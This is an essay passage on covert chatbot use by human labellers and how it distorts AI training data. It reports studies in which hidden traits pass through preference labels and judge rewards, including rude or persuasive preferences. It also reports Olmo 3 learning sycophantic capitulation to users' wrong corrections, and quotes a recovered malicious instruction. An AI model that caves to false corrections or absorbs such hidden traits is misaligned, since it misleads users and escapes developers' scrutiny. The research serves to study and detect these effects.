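Preference labels contain far less information than text, but they can also carry traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences for each prompt. They told a second copy of the model to love a particular animal and used it as the judge. They compared the probability this judge gave each sequence with the probability a neutral version gave it, then labeled the sequence with the highest relative probability as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected.

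The researchers trained one student on these choices and another on the same choices reversed. After DPO, the two students' preference for the target animal differed by about 13 points for cats and for lions, but by only 1.4 points for pandas.

This is weaker evidence about copied labels than it first appears, because the researchers read the judge's internal probabilities, while a contractor sees only the chatbot's stated choice. When Magistrali and colleagues asked the judge to name the sequence it preferred, the transfer failed. If it had worked, the student trained on normal labels would have shown the stronger preference on well over half of the test questions. It did so on none for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge already trained to have the bias did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats.

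Reinforcement learning gives similarly modest results. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kim and Choi trained students on their own lists of numbers or invented words, using only a judge's scores as the reward. The judge's favourite animal detectably influenced the student in 17 of 48 settings. To illustrate the scale, they describe an effect that changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. The same process could carry worse traits, though. In tests with judges that favoured undesirable answers, such as rude, harsh or persuasive ones, some students picked up the judge's preference.

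The most worrying example comes from the data used to train Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published the data and the recipe. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, investigated why its 7-billion-parameter version gives in to users who wrongly correct it. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

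Nearly half of the preference pairs ranked an answer from Qwen3-32B above one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user, and the student learned this tendency as well as the difference in quality. A student trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

Someone reading the data would not have noticed anything wrong. Of about 260,000 records, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those contained the unwanted behaviour. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that an automated method had linked to the behaviour made little difference.

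Covert AI use could produce a similar pattern by accident. Suppose a developer pays experts to write better answers than its current model gives, and some of them paste in answers from a stronger chatbot. The developer would then train its model to prefer that chatbot's answers, along with any flattery in them, while believing that experts wrote them. The pattern would probably be weaker than in Olmo 3, because the experts would use various chatbots and some would write their own answers.

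Checking a dataset as a whole may reveal what a reader of single records misses. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that searches for a written instruction that would explain a dataset's influence. The researchers tested it on 25,000 pairs selected from 740,000 to pass on sycophancy or misalignment, and recovered instructions that reflected the hidden trait, including "Your sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others." This is promising, but the deliberate selection concentrated the signal in those pairs, and a careless workforce would spread it more thinly.

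### A narrower range of opinion

AI-written answers can also do harm without a hidden signal, by being too similar to each other. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) compared answers people wrote for three studies before ChatGPT with answers generated by language models. The AI answers were more alike and more positive, especially when describing social groups in response to sensitive questions. Janet Xu told Stanford Graduate School of Business that people's survey answers usually include "some amount of snark", which was missing from the suspicious replies a colleague first noticed.

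The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of real AI use, because the researchers had models generate complete answers. A participant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a complaint may keep the complaint. But the direction of the bias still matters for alignment data, because developers often want to know what people dislike.

Suppose 60% of people would find an answer offensive, but a chatbot consistently labels it harmless. If 30% of raters copy the chatbot, only 42% of the labels will be "offensive", and the majority verdict will change to "harmless". Hiring more raters from the same pool would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result, because the new raters would copy at the same rate.

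Averages can also hide a change in which opinions appear. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, unaided annotators said only 4 of the 200 excerpts were about basing vaccine decisions on data. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions put the number at 19. A health department using the second set of labels would have thought this motive was nearly five times as common as the unaided annotators found.

Model collapse is a more extreme form of narrowing. When each generation of models trains mainly on the previous generation's output, errors build up and rare kinds of text disappear. Keeping the human data alongside the new AI data limits the damage because each new batch has less influence than the one before. Suppose each generation estimates an average using a fresh batch of data produced by the previous generation. If each batch replaces the last, the variance of the error after ten generations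 is ten times what it was after one. If each batch is added to the earlier ones, the variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times its first-generation value, which never exceeds 1.65 times that value.

Covert AI use weakens this protection because some of the data developers keep as human data was made by AI. But model collapse takes repeated rounds of training, while a biased judge or a missing complaint can mislead developers the first time they use the data.

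### The case for AI labels

Developers have obtained good results by openly replacing human labels with AI labels. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares pairs of answers using a written list of principles, and its choices train the preference model. The general method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), human evaluators had no statistically significant preference between models trained on AI feedback and on human feedback for summarising or helpful dialogue, but they rated the AI-feedback version as more harmless.

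In some open recipes, no human or model judges the individual answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter model with answers from a model half that size, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. Training on these pairs worked about as well as training on GPT-4o's choices between the same answers, except on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025) adopted the same idea and describes preference tuning as a way to improve the model's capabilities rather than mainly to match human values.

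These results are strong evidence that covert copying often does little harm. When a developer wants a model to summarise well, a label is useful because it helps identify the better summary, and a good chatbot can provide that label as reliably as a tired contractor. In *AltRA-Test*, Gemini agreed with two human raters more than a typical third person did, so a worker who copies from it might improve the dataset. The developer would lose money by paying a dollar for a label worth less than a cent, but the copying would not make the model less safe.

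The argument is persuasive for tasks where people largely agree on what is good and the developer only wants a capable model. It is weaker when the developer can't control which AI feedback it gets. In constitutional AI, the developer chooses the judge and writes the principles, whereas a contractor may use any chatbot with whatever prompt is quickest, and change both the next day. Good results with a carefully chosen judge don't show that an unknown one is safe. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* notes that basic AI feedback has sometimes made models less correct, which led researchers to suggest mixing it with human feedback.

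Researchers know that AI feedback can match human feedback because human evaluators compared the resulting models. If many of those evaluators had copied their verdicts from a chatbot, the experiment would have measured the models against a chatbot's judgments instead of people's. A developer that replaces most of its human labels with AI labels may still need a smaller number of genuine human ones to find out whether the replacement worked.

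### What honest labelling would repair

An advocate of AI feedback could accept all this and reply that the problem is concealment, so contractors should be free to use chatbots as long as the record names the model. Concealment does account for much of the damage, as the two training recipes that Blank and colleagues studied illustrate. The Olmo 3 records identify the model behind each answer, so the researchers could compare the models' sycophancy, reverse the labels and find the cause. They could not do the same calculation for Tülu 3, another open recipe, because the specific models were not recorded.

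Records also let developers test judges for preference leakage. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, includes a check on whether a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's output. The check flags a bias only if the Claude judge's scores differ from a control judge's in the expected direction by more than chance would explain. Developers can run it only if they know which models trained on Claude's output.

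When the source of a text is known, some of the bias can also be corrected. Li and colleagues selected comparisons that included an answer from a documented student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student than its rival. Calibrating the judge on separate examples cut this difference from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing only the judge's prompt did not help.

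AI data that is labelled as such can make a small amount of human data more useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes methods that combine plentiful but biased AI labels with a few good human ones. In a simple version, a judge model compares a new chatbot with an old one on 10,000 prompts and picks the new one 55% of the time. People label 500 of the same comparisons and pick the new one 49% of the time, while the judge again picks it 55% of the time on those 500. The judge's rate is six points higher than the human rate, so subtracting six points from its result on all 10,000 prompts gives a corrected estimate of 49%.

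Now suppose that workers secretly copied 30% of the 500 human labels from the same judge. The human figure rises to 50.8%, the judge's bias seems to be only 4.2 points, and the corrected result becomes 50.8%. Leaving sampling error aside, the developer would release a chatbot that most people like less than the old one. In this example, the developer can use human labels to correct the AI labels it knows about, but the copied labels cause an error because they are among the labels used for that correction.

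Honest records would have let the developer discard those 150 labels, but not recover what the 150 people thought. If the remaining 350 are a fair sample, the developer loses only some precision. If the workers mostly copied on difficult comparisons, or if people from one country needed a chatbot's help with English more than others did, the remaining labels will misrepresent the opinions the developer wanted.

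Telling annotators that a suggestion comes from AI doesn't keep their judgment independent either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested this by heading the suggestions "Suggested tags from AI" for one group. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had given. With suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the page presented them, and disclosing the source did not bring the share back down to 40%.

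Ordinary quality checks would have missed the change. Annotators who saw suggestions failed the test questions no more often than those who didn't, and most groups reported more confidence in their answers. When the page highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38%. A developer that treats agreement as a sign of quality would have preferred these labels to labels chosen without suggestions.

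The annotators were crowdworkers with a deliberately ambiguous task, so experts might resist suggestions better. But the comparison does separate the two losses. The annotators read the excerpts, knew in one condition that the advice came from an AI, and were free to reject it. Nobody concealed anything from the researchers. The labels still moved most of the way towards the model's, and no later statistical weighting could recover the choices the same people would have made alone.

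Having annotators label examples before they see a model's labels protects their independence better than disclosure does. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset for identifying speakers' attributes, used this order. The model still caught examples that people had overlooked, such as a remark in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

A developer that worked this way could save both the first choice and the revised one. The first would serve as the human label, and the difference between the two would measure how much the model had influenced the rater. The method still depends on the rater not consulting a chatbot in another window before the first choice.
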